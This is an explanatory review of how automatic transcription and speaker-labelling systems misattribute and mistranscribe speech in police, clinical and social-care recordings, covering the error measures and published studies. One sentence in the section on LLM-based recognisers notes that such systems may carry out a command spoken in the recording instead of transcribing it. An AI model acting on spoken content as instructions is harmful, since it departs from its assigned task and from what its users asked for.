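# Speaker Misattribution and Transcription Error in Noisy High-Stakes Recordings

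## From recording to official record: the steps and the error measures

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded speech into text. Police forces, hospitals and social services now run it on conversations between several people, then pass the transcript to a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which drafts the report or clinical note. A person reads, corrects and signs the draft. Mistakes can enter at any step. Some are wrong words, and others are speaker misattributions, where the software credits words to someone who did not say them. Misattribution can happen even when every word is right.

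The US Justice Department's COPS Office (2025) described Axon's Draft One and Truleo's Field Notes, which draft police reports from body-worn camera recordings. In medicine, ambient scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 27 such products were in use in Britain's National Health Service in August 2026, none regulated as a medical device. Dozens of English local authorities are piloting similar tools in social care assessments, according to *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026), and the National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement* (2026) describes one that probation officers use in meetings. Lauren Harrington, a forensic speech researcher at the University of York, told a House of Lords committee that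 several police forces were exploring speech recognition for 999 emergency calls and body-worn video.

Attributing words to the wrong speaker can do as much damage as getting a word wrong. Kuhn's *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (2026), a review of how ambient scribes work, gives two medical cases. In one, a clinician's question becomes something the patient reported, and in the other, a relative's illness becomes the patient's own. Both errors can happen without a misheard word, and both read naturally in the finished note. For criminal evidence, Harrington's *Written evidence (POL0002)* treats accuracy about what people said and who said it as a single requirement.

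### The chain, step by step

In a hypothetical domestic call, a police officer's body-worn camera is running when the officer asks a woman, "Did you hit him?" She answers, "No, he hit me." A man a few metres away says, "I never touched her," which brings the exchange to twelve words.

First, the microphone turns sound into an electrical signal, which the device measures thousands of times a second and stores as numbers. Kuhn points out that each later step works from the previous step's data and has no access to the encounter itself. If the woman had shaken her head instead of answering, there would be nothing to transcribe. The man is also at a disadvantage because he is standing further from the camera than the officer wearing it.

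Speech detection, also called voice activity detection, then separates speech from silence, wind, traffic and radio noise. If the software classifies the man's line as background noise, no later step receives it, and the transcript will contain a question and an answer but not his denial.

Speaker labelling, or diarization, divides the speech into stretches and compares how the voices sound to mark which stretches come from the same speaker. It gives each stretch a start time, an end time and a generic label such as "Speaker 0" or "Speaker 1", but does not identify which speaker is the officer. Speech recognition produces the words, usually with a time for each.

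The words then have to be matched to the speaker labels. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (Vishnoi, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for body-camera audio that runs speaker labelling and speech recognition as separate branches. The system removes noise from the audio for the labelling branch but only evens out the loudness for the recognition branch, because noise removal made the transcription worse in the paper's experiments. It then assigns each word to the speaker whose stretch covers most of that word's duration, or to the nearest stretch if the word falls outside all of them. Because this rule doesn't depend on meaning, the man's "I never" can be assigned to the woman if the labelling branch places the change of voice half a second late, even when the resulting sentence is odd.

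Role assignment identifies the person behind each anonymous label. Speaker 0 is the officer, Speaker 1 the woman and Speaker 2 the man. In a clinic, the roles are clinician, patient and perhaps a relative or an interpreter. This step is easy to overlook because a transcript with separated voices already looks finished.

Some products combine these steps. *OmniEye* (2026), a system for reviewing police video, uses a model that processes sound and picture together and writes a transcript with speaker labels such as "OFFICER_1" and "DISPATCH". It carries a list of known speakers from one part of the video to the next, and it can use the visible scene to work out who is talking, which is an advantage over using sound alone. But labelling, recognition and role assignment no longer produce separate outputs to inspect, which Vishnoi and colleagues give as a reason for building their own system in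 modules.

The language model then writes the draft. Axon's *Draft One* product card (2025) lists the input as the transcript, or several transcripts from different officers' cameras, plus whatever context the officer types or dictates. The COPS Office notes that, as of January 2025, neither Draft One nor Field Notes could use what the video shows. A model that works only from text receives a wrong speaker label in the same form as a correct one.

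In the last step, with both police products, the officer picks a category of incident, reads the software's draft, fills in bracketed gaps, edits, and signs to vouch for its accuracy. The text then goes into the department's records management system. The draft becomes the record only once a person has signed and filed it.

The recording and the first draft may not be kept as long as the official record. The American digital-rights group EFF reported in 2025 that Axon does not store the model's original draft, so nobody can later compare it with the version the officer filed. *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (Hilborne, 2026) quotes Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE, who complains that some transcription tools used by social workers delete even the audio within 30 days as standard. If a parent in a care case says "I didn't say that" after the audio has been deleted,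 the court has only the written version.

### Counting the errors

Researchers score these systems against a reference transcript, a careful human transcript with the speakers marked. (For really bad recordings this is already a problem. Harrington says that with poor audio it is practically impossible to know what people really said, so the error rates below assume a recording clear enough for a careful listener to settle.) The oldest and most common measure is word error rate, or WER:

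$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here *S* is the number of substituted words, *D* the number of deleted words, *I* the number of inserted words, and *N* the number of words in the reference. A program aligns the two texts and finds the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other. Inserted words increase the numerator but not the denominator, so a very bad transcript can score above 100%.

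Now take three faulty transcripts of the exchange at the domestic call.

In Version A, the officer asks "Did you hit them?" This is one substitution in twelve words, a WER of 1/12, or 8.3%. Anyone who reads on will understand the question, so the error does little harm.

In Version B, the software dropped "never", so the man's denial became the admission "I touched her." This is one deletion in twelve words, which again gives a WER of 8.3%.

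Version C has all twelve words right but attributes the man's line to the woman, who now says "No, he hit me. I never touched her." The WER is zero because it compares only words. But the man's denial has disappeared from the transcript, and the woman now appears to be answering an accusation about some other woman.

To catch Version C, a measure has to take account of speakers. Diarization error rate, or DER, does this in units of time:

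$$\text{DER} = \frac{\text{missed speech} + \text{false speech} + \text{confused speakers}}{\text{total speech time}}$$

Missed speech is talk that the software did not detect, false speech is noise that it labeled as talk, and confusion is talk labeled with the wrong speaker. Suppose each of the three lines lasts two seconds. Version C then has two seconds of confusion in six seconds of speech, a DER of 33.3%. Versions A and B have a DER of zero because every stretch of speech is correctly placed, though one of them contains a false admission. Published figures also depend on the "collar", a margin around the start and end of each utterance that some researchers leave unscored. *Speaker Tracking* (2026) uses no collar, which is the strict choice. A wider collar will give a lower DER for the same output.

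Time is an awkward unit when the thing at stake is a sentence. Word attribution error counts words instead:

$$\text{word attribution error} = \frac{\text{words given to the wrong speaker}}{\text{words in the software's transcript}}$$

In Version C this is 4/12, or 33.3%. In Version B it is zero, since all eleven surviving words are attributed to the right person. The measure misses deleted words because they have no speaker label, which is why *Joint Speech Recognition and Speaker Diarization via Sequence Transduction* (2019), an early source for this kind of measure under the name "word diarization error rate", says it should be reported together with WER. *Iterative LLM-based improvement for French Clinical Interview Transcription and Speaker Diarization* (2026) uses the same name for the sum of WER and the share of correct words attributed to the wrong speaker. Version B scores 8.3% by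 that formula and zero by the 2019 formula.

Per-speaker word error rate, known as cpWER, puts words and speakers into one figure. (The letters stand for "concatenated minimum-permutation".) *DiarizationLM* (2024) sets out the recipe: join up everything each speaker says, in the reference and in the software's transcript; compute the errors for every possible pairing of the software's labels with the real people; keep the lowest result. As a formula,

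$$\text{cpWER} = \min_{\pi} \frac{\sum_{k} (S_k + D_k + I_k)}{N}$$

where *k* runs over the speakers, π is a pairing of labels with people, and *N* is again the number of words in the whole reference.

In Version C, the officer's four words match. The woman's stream has eight words where the reference has four, so there are four insertions. The man has no stream. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) explains that scorers fill his place with an empty transcript, so his four words count as deletions. That makes eight errors in twelve words, or 66.7%. The one misplaced line counts twice, as insertions in the woman's stream and as deletions in the man's. A smaller toy example in *Listening to Multi-talker Conversations* (2024) has the same structure, with no errors when the scorer ignores speakers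 and two insertions plus two deletions under cpWER.

| | What changed | WER | DER (equal-length lines) | Word attribution error | cpWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | "them" for "him" | 8.3% | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Version B | "never" dropped | 8.3% | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Version C | man's line given to the woman | 0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 66.7% |

The double counting isn't reliable, though. Suppose the software also gave the woman's "No, he hit me" to the man, in a longer recording where other lines establish which label belongs to whom. Each of them would then have four wrong words in place of four right ones. Von Neumann and colleagues note that the scoring minimizes the total number of errors, so it merges insertions and deletions into substitutions wherever it can. The two misplaced lines would therefore add eight substitutions, the same number of errors that one misplaced line adds.

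The pairing step creates a worse gap. Suppose the software separates the three voices perfectly, but role assignment labels the man's voice "woman" and the woman's voice "man" throughout. The report then has the woman denying that she touched anybody and the man saying that he was hit. Scoring uses the best match between labels and people, so it pairs the label "man" with the woman and counts no error. WER, DER, word attribution error and cpWER are all zero. These measures test whether the software kept the voices apart, so a separate check is needed to find out whether it named each voice correctly.

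The measures can differ widely on the same test. In 2026, Vishnoi and colleagues tested their system on eight recordings, about 31 minutes in all, and got a WER of 32.44%, a DER of 44.71% and a word attribution error of 9.73%. The word attribution error covers only words that made it into the transcript, so it does not mean that nine in ten spoken words were attributed to the right person. More than half of the DER was speech that the software missed altogether (23.00 points, against 7.71 for confused speakers). The test was also small, and only four of the recordings came from body-worn cameras. The rest included parliamentary debates and a television interview. The WER is based on 484 reference words, far too few for half an hour of talk, so it presumably covers only part of the material.

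### Critical utterances

Versions A and B have identical scores in every column of the table, but one of them could help convict a man. An average doesn't show this because it counts errors without recording which words were wrong or who said them. Von Neumann and colleagues note that a missing filler word matters little while a missing negation may change the meaning, but they leave that difference out of their analysis.

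The longer the recording, the less a single error changes the WER. In a 5,000-word interview, omitting the word "never" adds only 0.02 percentage points. A 2% WER on that interview means a hundred errors, which may all be in fillers such as "um" and "you know" or may include a word that decides the case.

A critical utterance is a statement whose wording or speaker could change a decision. Examples include admissions, denials, consent to a search or an operation, and statements of an allergy or a dose. In Harrington's example, one missing word turns "I did not do it" into "I did do it". At the domestic call, the woman's answer and the man's denial are both critical. A tester can count how many critical utterances a transcript records with both the right words and the right speaker. Version A records both correctly, and Versions B and C record one each. The transcript that swaps the man's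 and woman's names records neither correctly, even though all its error scores are zero.

There is some evidence from medicine that the ordinary error measures do not capture how much a mistake matters. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, compared patients' lines from 21 follow-up calls after cataract surgery and 21 mock general-practice consultations with a commercial speech recogniser's transcripts. Two clinicians judged whether each mistake would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition and, if so, whether the clinical impact was minimal or significant. They rated 298 pairs of correct and transcribed lines. The researchers excluded 20 pairs that differed only in non-word sounds. Across the remaining 278, WER and many alternatives, including measures designed to compare meaning, correlated poorly with the clinicians' ratings. In one of the paper's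 illustrations, a single substitution turns "there is some extra bleeding" into "there isn't some extra bleeding". The study covers only wrong words in the patient's side of each conversation, so it does not measure how often a wrong speaker would have changed a clinician's mind.

It also shows that people do not fully agree on what is critical. The two clinicians gave the same rating to 79% of the 298 pairs before meeting to settle their differences. Most of the disagreements were between "no impact" and "minimal impact", which is reassuring because a list of critical utterances mainly has to catch the serious cases.

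A harder problem is that some lines become critical only later. The officer who signs the report that evening may not care who said "the keys were in my coat", but the answer may decide the case once somebody disputes who was driving.

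## How software decides who is speaking, and where it fails

Transcription software usually decides who is speaking from the sound alone. It detects speech, computes a numerical profile of the voice in each short piece, groups similar profiles under one speaker label, and matches the words to those labels. A mistake at any of these steps can attribute an answer to the person who asked the question. The body-camera system that Vishnoi and colleagues described in July 2026 is a useful example because they published its settings.

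### Finding the speech

For each moment *t* of the recording, a neural network called Pyannote outputs a probability *p(t)* that somebody is talking. A stretch of speech begins when the probability rises past one threshold and ends when it drops below another. Using two thresholds keeps the result from switching on and off in the middle of a word. The system then joins stretches less than 150 milliseconds apart and deletes any shorter than 100 milliseconds, on the assumption that they are clicks or thumps. Its speech recogniser can take at most 30 seconds of audio, so it cuts longer stretches at a point where *p(t)* is low.

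Short answers are at risk from the start. An ordinary spoken "no" lasts longer than 100 milliseconds, so the deletion rule shouldn't remove one that the detector caught in full. But if the woman at the domestic call says it quietly from behind a door while the police radio is going, the probability might pass the threshold only for the loudest part of the vowel, perhaps 80 milliseconds, and the rule would then delete her answer. Looser settings would keep it but would also mistake more slammed doors for speech.

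In the paper's test, the detector on the speaker-labelling branch found 77.2% of the speech and missed 22.8%. Missed speech accounted for 23.0 points of the whole system's 44.7-point DER, so nearly all of that loss probably happened at detection, the first step, and better voice comparison could not have recovered it. False speech added another 14.0 points.

A speech detector also can't tell a person in the room from a voice on a screen. In January 2026, at a scene in Heber City, Utah, transcription software picked up dialogue from the film *The Princess and the Frog*, and the AI-drafted report described the officer turning into a frog, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI turns bodycam footage into text. Can it keep the speakers straight?* (2026). Anyone would catch that error, but if the film had been a crime drama in which a man makes a threat, the officer reading the draft might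 not have noticed.

### Turning a voice into numbers

The next component converts each piece of speech into a list of numbers of fixed length, called a speaker embedding. Engineers train it on recordings of many known people, so that two recordings of one person produce similar lists and recordings of different people produce dissimilar ones. Nvidia's TitaNet, the embedding network in the body-camera system, learned from about 16,600 speakers. A common way to compare two lists *a* and *b* is their cosine similarity:

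$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Identical lists have a similarity of 1. Real embeddings contain a couple of hundred numbers or more, but two are enough for an example. If the officer's first two lines give (0.9, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.5), their similarity is 0.99. If the man's line gives (0.3, 0.9), its similarity to the officer's first line is 0.67.

Whether 0.67 means "same person" depends on a cut-off that the designers choose. Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026), in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, describe a meeting transcription system of their own, ThyVoice, which treats two samples as one person from 0.5 upwards but adds new audio to a stored voice profile only from 0.7. By the 0.5 rule, the officer and the man in the example would be the same person. (A cut-off only makes sense for the embedding network that its designers tuned it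 on, so the comparison is purely illustrative.)

The numbers describe the sound that reached the microphone, which depends on distance, echo, wind and shouting as well as on whose voice it was. The software may rate two brothers' voices as more alike than one brother's voice before and after he gets angry. Vishnoi and colleagues add that TitaNet's training recordings differ a good deal from body-camera audio, where people move about, radios interrupt and loud sounds overload the microphone.

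Short answers are a problem here too. A "no" lasts perhaps a quarter of a second and is mostly a single vowel, so the embedding reflects the vowel as much as the voice. A longer window makes the embedding steadier, but in a quick exchange it also captures the end of the question, so the resulting profile mixes two people. The body-camera system computes embeddings over windows of several lengths and combines them, which reduces the trade-off but doesn't remove it.

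### Grouping the voice profiles

The software normally has to estimate how many people were present. In the simplest method of grouping, each piece of speech starts as its own group, and the program keeps joining the two most similar groups until the best remaining match falls below a cut-off. The number of groups left becomes the number of speakers in the transcript. A cut-off that is too strict can split one person into two speakers, while one that is too loose can put two people under the same label.

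Vispute and colleagues measured how often this goes wrong in 129 English office meetings of three to seven people, about 13 hours in all, each recorded on a single device in the room. They tested the systems on the original recordings, then again after mixing in background noise, muffled voices and brief knocks. On average, the speech had roughly ten times the power of the added noise, a milder condition than at a roadside. Their company built ThyVoice, one of the systems tested, though the results below don't all favour it.

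On the clean recordings, AssemblyAI's commercial service found the right number of speakers most often, in 73% of meetings, and OpenAI's speaker-labelling model least often, in 33%. With noise, the best score was 59%, from an open research tool called DiariZen, and OpenAI's fell to 11%. Noise also raised the share of speaker groups from Deepgram's Nova-3 that mixed more than one person's voice, from 13.1% to 37.5%. OpenAI's model tended instead to split one person's speech between several speaker labels, which happened to a third of the speakers under noise.

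In a police report or clinical note, merging two speakers is more dangerous than splitting one. A split leaves an extra "Speaker 4" in the transcript, so a reader can see that something is wrong and relabel the lines. After a merger, role assignment attaches one name to the single label, and the man's and the woman's words appear under the same name with nothing to suggest that two people were talking.

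People who come and go make grouping harder. A neighbour who leans in, says six words and leaves gives the software little to build a group from, so it may well assign those words to the most similar existing voice. If someone walks off and returns ten minutes later, out of breath and on the other side of the camera, the software may label them as a new speaker.

Long recordings add another difficulty because software often processes them in pieces. In *Towards AI-Driven Policing*, Srbinovska, Srbinovska and colleagues (2025) worked with video from the police department in Rochester, New York. They first cut the audio into 15-second pieces to save computer memory, but this broke up conversations and made speakers hard to follow, so they moved to 30 seconds. In recordings longer than about half an hour, their system often began to confuse or switch speakers later in the encounter. The researchers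 reported these problems from observation and did not count the errors. A complete switch can be hard to notice because the rest of the transcript may still make sense with the names reversed.

Vispute and colleagues tested how well transcription systems keep track of speakers, using two dinner-party recordings, each more than two hours long with four people. The systems received the audio in pieces of about five minutes, and a separate voice-matching service linked the speakers from one piece to the next. The commercial service ElevenLabs had a per-speaker word error rate of 44% when the scorer could match labels to people separately in each piece, and 74% when each person had to keep one label throughout. Its linked transcripts listed 27 speakers for the eight people recorded. ThyVoice's error rate rose only from 54% to 55%. Per-piece scoring doesn't test whether "Speaker 1" on page two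 is the same person as "Speaker 1" on page nine, which most users would assume.

### Giving each word a speaker

The last step joins the labels to the words. For a word *w* and labelled stretches *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, the body-camera system's rule of greatest shared time is:

$$\text{speaker}(w) = \text{speaker of } d_k, \qquad k=\arg\max_i\,|\,w\cap d_i\,|$$

The rule is transparent and gives the same answer every time, but it inherits whatever went wrong earlier.

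Suppose the officer says "Did you hit him?" from second 10.0 to 11.0 of the recording, the woman says "No" from 11.2 to 11.5, and the officer says "Are you sure?" from 11.9 to 12.7. The labelling branch misses her "No". The system joins neighbouring stretches from the same speaker when the gap is two seconds or less, and the officer's two lines are 0.9 seconds apart, so the officer gets a single stretch from 10.0 to 12.7. The recognition branch, which runs the speech detector on its own version of the audio, does pick up the "No". Because the word lies entirely inside the officer's stretch, the transcript attributes everything to the officer: "Did you hit him? No. Are you sure?"

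A careful reader would probably work out what happened. A language model drafting a report might too, or it might write that the woman did not answer. The output file is little help, because it has a confidence score for each word but none for the choice of speaker. In that file, the "No" that fell wholly inside the wrong person's stretch looks the same as a correctly labelled word.

### When two people speak at once

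Many systems assign each word to only one speaker, which works until two people talk at once. If the man says "I never touched her" over the woman's "he hit me", the recogniser has to fit both into one stream of text. It can keep the louder line and drop the other, or mix the two together. If the labelling step has marked only one person as speaking at that moment, the system assigns any surviving words from the other person to the wrong speaker.

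Vispute and colleagues tested services from ElevenLabs, AssemblyAI and Deepgram, all of which assigned one speaker to each word and did not list anyone else who was talking. A customer therefore cannot see from the output where speech overlapped, even if the products detect it internally. For five components that do produce a timeline of speakers, the researchers measured recall, the share of overlapping speech that each one marked as overlapping.

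| Component, as tested in 2026 | Office meetings | Office meetings with added noise | Dinner parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiariZen md | 79.9% | 55.1% | 26.3% |
| DiariZen md-v2 (used in ThyVoice) | 78.5% | 53.0% | 24.5% |
| PyannoteAI Precision-2 | 68.0% | 53.6% | 24.8% |
| Pyannote Community-1 | 51.7% | 40.0% | 20.4% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o Transcribe Diarize | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

In the office meetings, with or without noise, the four DiariZen and Pyannote components were right more than nine times in ten when they marked an overlap, so the problem is the overlap they miss. At the dinner parties, they failed to mark anybody as speaking during a fifth or more of the overlapping time. Nobody has published the same test on police audio, but four people talking over each other in a kitchen is probably closer to a domestic call than an office meeting is.

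Overlap also complicates scoring. To calculate a DER for a service that only labels words, a scorer must group the words into speaking turns and decide how long a pause to bridge. Vispute and colleagues could move ElevenLabs' DER on the clean meetings anywhere between 37% and 56% by changing only that pause length.

One remedy is to separate the voices before transcribing them. The microphone records a sum,

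$$x(t)=s_1(t)+s_2(t)+n(t)$$

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two voices and *n* is the noise, and a neural network estimates the two voices from their total. There are endlessly many pairs of signals that add up to the same recording, so the network has to rely on what it learned about how speech sounds. Srbinovska and colleagues used a separation model called SepReformer on the Rochester footage. It worked when there were two speakers. With three or more overlapping, or with rapid interruptions, it struggled, sometimes confusing speakers or adding artefacts to the sound. They point out that these are the incidents police managers most want to review.

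Even when software cleanly separates two overlapping voices, it still has to identify the speaker on each track. ThyVoice compares each track with the voice profiles it built from the non-overlapping speech and discards any track that matches none of them well enough. Vispute and colleagues tested several ways of handling overlap on 20 of the clean meetings. Per-speaker word error rate was 34% with separation and matching, 43% when the recogniser received the mixed sound, and 55% when the system skipped the overlapping passages.

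ThyVoice's caution also leads it to leave words out, though. In the noisy meetings, words missing from a speaker's lines made up about three quarters of its errors, while most of the errors from OpenAI's model were wrong words, extra words or words under the wrong name. I would rather have the missing words if the transcript marked the gaps, because an unmarked omission can remove a denial just as thoroughly as a wrong label can.

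### What the body-camera test scored

The body-camera system had a DER of 44.7% and a WER of 32.4%, but its word attribution error was 9.7% because that measure counts only words that reached the transcript. Similarly, the system detected 77% of the speech and gave 7.7% of the total to the wrong person, which is about a tenth of the speech it detected.

It is less clear what the word figures cover. The WER is based on 484 reference words, about three minutes of talk, and the paper does not specify which audio they come from. The attribution figure of 9.73% cannot be a share of the 465 words in the software's transcript of that material, since 45 wrong words would give 9.68% and 46 would give 9.89%. The figure therefore either covers different words or averages the scores of several recordings.

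The reference timings raise another doubt. The paper's sample annotation gives times in whole seconds, and one speaker's reply, "We are, yes", starts and ends at second three, so it has no duration. If the scoring used timings like these, a system that placed the reply perfectly would still have been penalised for false speech, and some of the 44.7% would come from the reference rather than the system. The test was so small that its figures are better evidence of where errors arise than of how often a police force should expect them.

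Vishnoi and colleagues also concluded that noise suppression helps speaker labelling and harms speech recognition. Their results support the second claim. In a development trial, WER was 29.8% when they only evened out the loudness and 37.0% when they ran a noise-removal program, DeepFilterNet, over the audio first. But DER also rose, from 41.1% to 44.1%. The finished system, which removes noise only for labelling, confused speakers less than a plain off-the-shelf pipeline (7.7 points against 9.5), but that may be because it also used a different speech detector and labelling model. Its overall DER was barely better (44.7% against 45.2%), and its WER was higher (32.4% against 29.7%). Sounding better to a human listener is therefore not a good enough reason to clean up a recording before transcription.

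Hasan, Charu and colleagues (2026) report far better results in *DeEscalWild*, for which they collected 1,500 police encounters from YouTube, TikTok and Facebook as training material for simulated de-escalation exercises. They found Pyannote unreliable for speaker labels and switched to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which takes in the audio directly and writes the words and speaker labels together. Two annotators checked 100 of the videos, which averaged 18 minutes, and found a WER between 0.8% and 0.9% and a DER between 6.3% and 8.2%.

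Part of the gap is surely real, since a model that follows the conversation can use a question to work out who must be answering. But part of it may come from how the test data was made. The researchers kept only videos whose first automatic transcript passed a filter for clear police encounters, which would tend to exclude recordings too poor to transcribe. And if the annotators began with Gemini's text and corrected what they noticed, every mistake they missed counted as correct. The remaining errors still came from familiar problems: wind, sirens, radio traffic, overlapping speech, confusion in scenes with several people, and a decline in quality over long recordings. Speaker labelling was still less accurate than transcription.

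### Real police footage and simulated consultations

The largest comparison on real police recordings had similar results. *AI vs. human transcription* (Piza and Reid, 2026) compared AI transcripts with human-edited ones for 176 body-camera videos from a large US police department, about 23 hours covering 73 incidents. It used several measures of text similarity to check the words, the list of speakers and the match between speakers and lines. The AI transcripts captured much of the same wording but did noticeably worse on the speakers, especially in complicated encounters with several people. Northeastern Global News, the news site of the researchers' university, reported that the AI had trouble when speakers switched turns. Piza and Reid consider the transcripts good enough for searching large collections of footage, but not for replacing human transcription where it matters who said something.

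"Human-edited" could mean that the editors typed from scratch or that they started from AI text. If they started from AI text, the words match partly because the editors kept the software's wording. The speaker result would be more reliable than the word result, because every difference would be a label that an editor deliberately changed, and the true number of wrong labels could be higher but not lower.

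In *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, Nolan and Burke (2026) tested Google's NotebookLM, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash in May and June 2025. They chose 12 sessions from 52 existing recordings of medical students interviewing actors who played patients. A physician transcribed each one by hand, listening at least three times, and a second physician checked the result. An average session lasted 14 minutes and had 2,226 words and 206 changes of speaker. Per session, the software missed or invented an average of 15 speaker changes (7.3%) and put 48 words under the wrong speaker (2.2%). About five of the speaker-change errors and about 19 errors in words or phrases changed the meaning in each session.

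Overlapping speech occurred 17 times in an average session and accounted for only 16.3% of the misattributed words. Sessions with more changes of speaker had more turn errors (a correlation of 0.62), while the correlation with the amount of overlap was weak (0.23). With only twelve sessions, a correlation needs to reach about 0.58 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. More turns also mean more opportunities for error, but the number of turns was not the only factor, since the software made 47 turn errors in one session and 9 in another with the same actor and the same number of turns (255).

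Nolan and Burke then had pairs of people re-enact six of the sessions from the transcripts, without the overlaps and a few feet from a microphone instead of under one in the ceiling. Misattributed words fell from 1.5% to 0.7%. The microphone, room, voices and interruptions all changed together, so the experiment can't cleanly separate their effects. But about half of the misattribution remained even with no interruptions and a close microphone, so asking people to speak one at a time will not be enough to get the labels right.

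The software got wrong or left out 7.2% of the words spoken by the actors playing patients, compared with 1.9% of the students' words. These word errors are separate from the misattributions, and three quarters of the actors' were omissions. The actors took as many turns as the students but spoke about a third as many words, or five or six words a turn compared with sixteen. The actors' higher error rate fits the trouble that software has with short answers, but the study did not test for this, and the ceiling microphone may have picked up the two people differently.

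Before choosing NotebookLM, the researchers tried three products on the same two sessions. NotebookLM had the lowest word error rate at 4.0%, followed by AssemblyAI at 10.4% and Otter.ai at 18.5%. AssemblyAI put the fewest words under the wrong speaker, at 1.4%, compared with 3.6% for NotebookLM and 8.9% for Otter.ai. Two sessions can't establish which product is better, but a hospital that compared only word error rates would have chosen NotebookLM, which misattributed more than twice as many words as AssemblyAI.

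## Wrong words and invented words

The recogniser transcribes whatever the speech detector passes on, including any engine noise or silence misclassified as speech. It produces the text piece by piece, basing each piece on both the audio and the words it has already written. When the audio is poor, it relies more on those earlier words and can produce a fluent sentence that nobody said.

### How a recogniser picks a word

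Much of the research concerns Whisper, which OpenAI described in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022). Whisper is still widely used. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports about 4.6 million monthly downloads of the large-v3 version from one popular model library.

One half of Whisper's network, the encoder, turns up to 30 seconds of sound into lists of numbers. The other half, the decoder, gives every entry in its vocabulary (words and parts of words) a probability of coming next. In the simplest setting it writes down the likeliest entry, adds it to the text so far and repeats the calculation:

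$$w_t = \arg\max_w P(w \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},X)$$

Here *X* is the sound and the other terms are the text already written. The decoder stops when the most likely entry is the end-of-text marker.

Suppose a patient says "fifteen milligrams" and the only serious rival is "fifty". Writing *h* for the earlier words, the odds between the two are roughly

$$\frac{P(\text{fifteen}\mid X,h)}{P(\text{fifty}\mid X,h)} \approx \frac{P(X\mid \text{fifteen})}{P(X\mid \text{fifty})}\times\frac{P(\text{fifteen}\mid h)}{P(\text{fifty}\mid h)}$$

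The first fraction on the right measures how much better the sound fits one word than the other, and the second measures how much more likely the training text makes that word. Suppose "fifty" was three times as common as "fifteen" in similar training sentences. On a clear recording, the sound might fit "fifteen" twenty times better, so the odds are almost seven to one for the right word. With a fan running, the sound might favour "fifteen" by only 1.5 to one, and the odds become two to one for "fifty". If noise hides the word completely, the first fraction is 1 and the odds depend only on the earlier words. These figures are made up, and a real network blends the two sources without computing either fraction. Zolkepli describes Whisper's decoder in the same way, as a language model that is steered by the sound and relies on learned text when the sound is weak or absent.

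Engineers keep language models in speech recognisers because they usually reduce errors. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) ran nine recognisers on recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. Wav2Vec2, which has no language model, had a word error rate of 32.2%, compared with 7.8% for Whisper large-v3 and 4.7% for the larger Qwen3-ASR model, in which a full language model writes the transcript. That model's error rate rose to only 7.4% when the researchers mixed in noise as powerful as the speech. Wav2Vec2 was trained only on audiobooks, so differences in training data explain part of the gap.

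The repairs are guesses, though. In another of their test sets, a speaker with an Indian accent read "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", and Whisper large-v3 wrote "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". The wrong sentence is the more ordinary one, so a reader without the audio would have no reason to question it.

Newer recognisers often follow the general design of Qwen3-ASR, which *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes as a speech encoder, a connecting network and a large language model. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists errors these systems can make that have little to do with mishearing, such as translating speech instead of transcribing it, carrying out a command spoken in the recording, or leaving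 out most of what people said.

### Negations, names and numbers

The word "not" is easy to lose because it is short, speakers often swallow it, and the sentence stays grammatical without it. In another illustration from Ellis and colleagues, a patient's "Well it's not painful, just a bit gritty" becomes "Well it's painful".

*Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how noise affects such errors by mixing different sounds into recordings of 272 simulated consultations and transcribing every version with Whisper large-v3 on fixed settings. Even without added noise, 19% of the transcripts affirmed at least one clinical finding that the patient had denied, or denied one that the patient had affirmed. With other people talking in the background, the share rose to 35% when the consultation had about thirty times the power of the background voices, and to 51% when it had about three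 times.

Background voices raised inserted words from 3.0% to as much as 14.6% of the reference transcript's length, while steady noise from offices, cafeterias and traffic added almost none. The mildest steady noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points, from 16.5% to 17.3%, but nearly doubled the share of the resulting clinical summaries that an AI judge rated unsafe. In the paper's examples of noisy transcripts, pain that had lasted "two hours" has lasted "two days", and a patient who could climb three or four flights of stairs before feeling breathless can manage only three or four steps.

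The words before a name often show that a name is coming but give little help with which one. If the sound is unclear, the software is likely to replace a rare name with a common one. *OSynth* (2026), a test of meeting transcription, found that names, numbers and technical terms made up roughly two thirds of the errors it sorted. Giving the software a list of the workplace's jargon recovered some terms but helped less with numbers, because the workplace documents contained few of them. A police force could likewise supply local street names, and a hospital could supply its list of medicines. But a list makes the software more likely to write every entry on it, so it could write a listed drug when the speaker named a similar one that wasn't listed.

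Medical vocabulary includes pairs of terms that differ by a syllable. In *AI_LectureNote* (2026), a small study of medical lectures in mixed Korean and English, the recogniser turned "lymphocyte" into "lipocyte" and "tissue edema" (a swelling) into "tissue adenoma" (a tumour). A later text-processing step corrected some mistakes, such as "Annihilation" for "Inhalation" in a lecture on anthrax, but it also changed the prevention of low potassium (hypokalemia) to the prevention of high potassium (hyperkalemia). One finished text mentioned ibuprofen, although the lecturer had not.

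### Text over silence, sirens and engines

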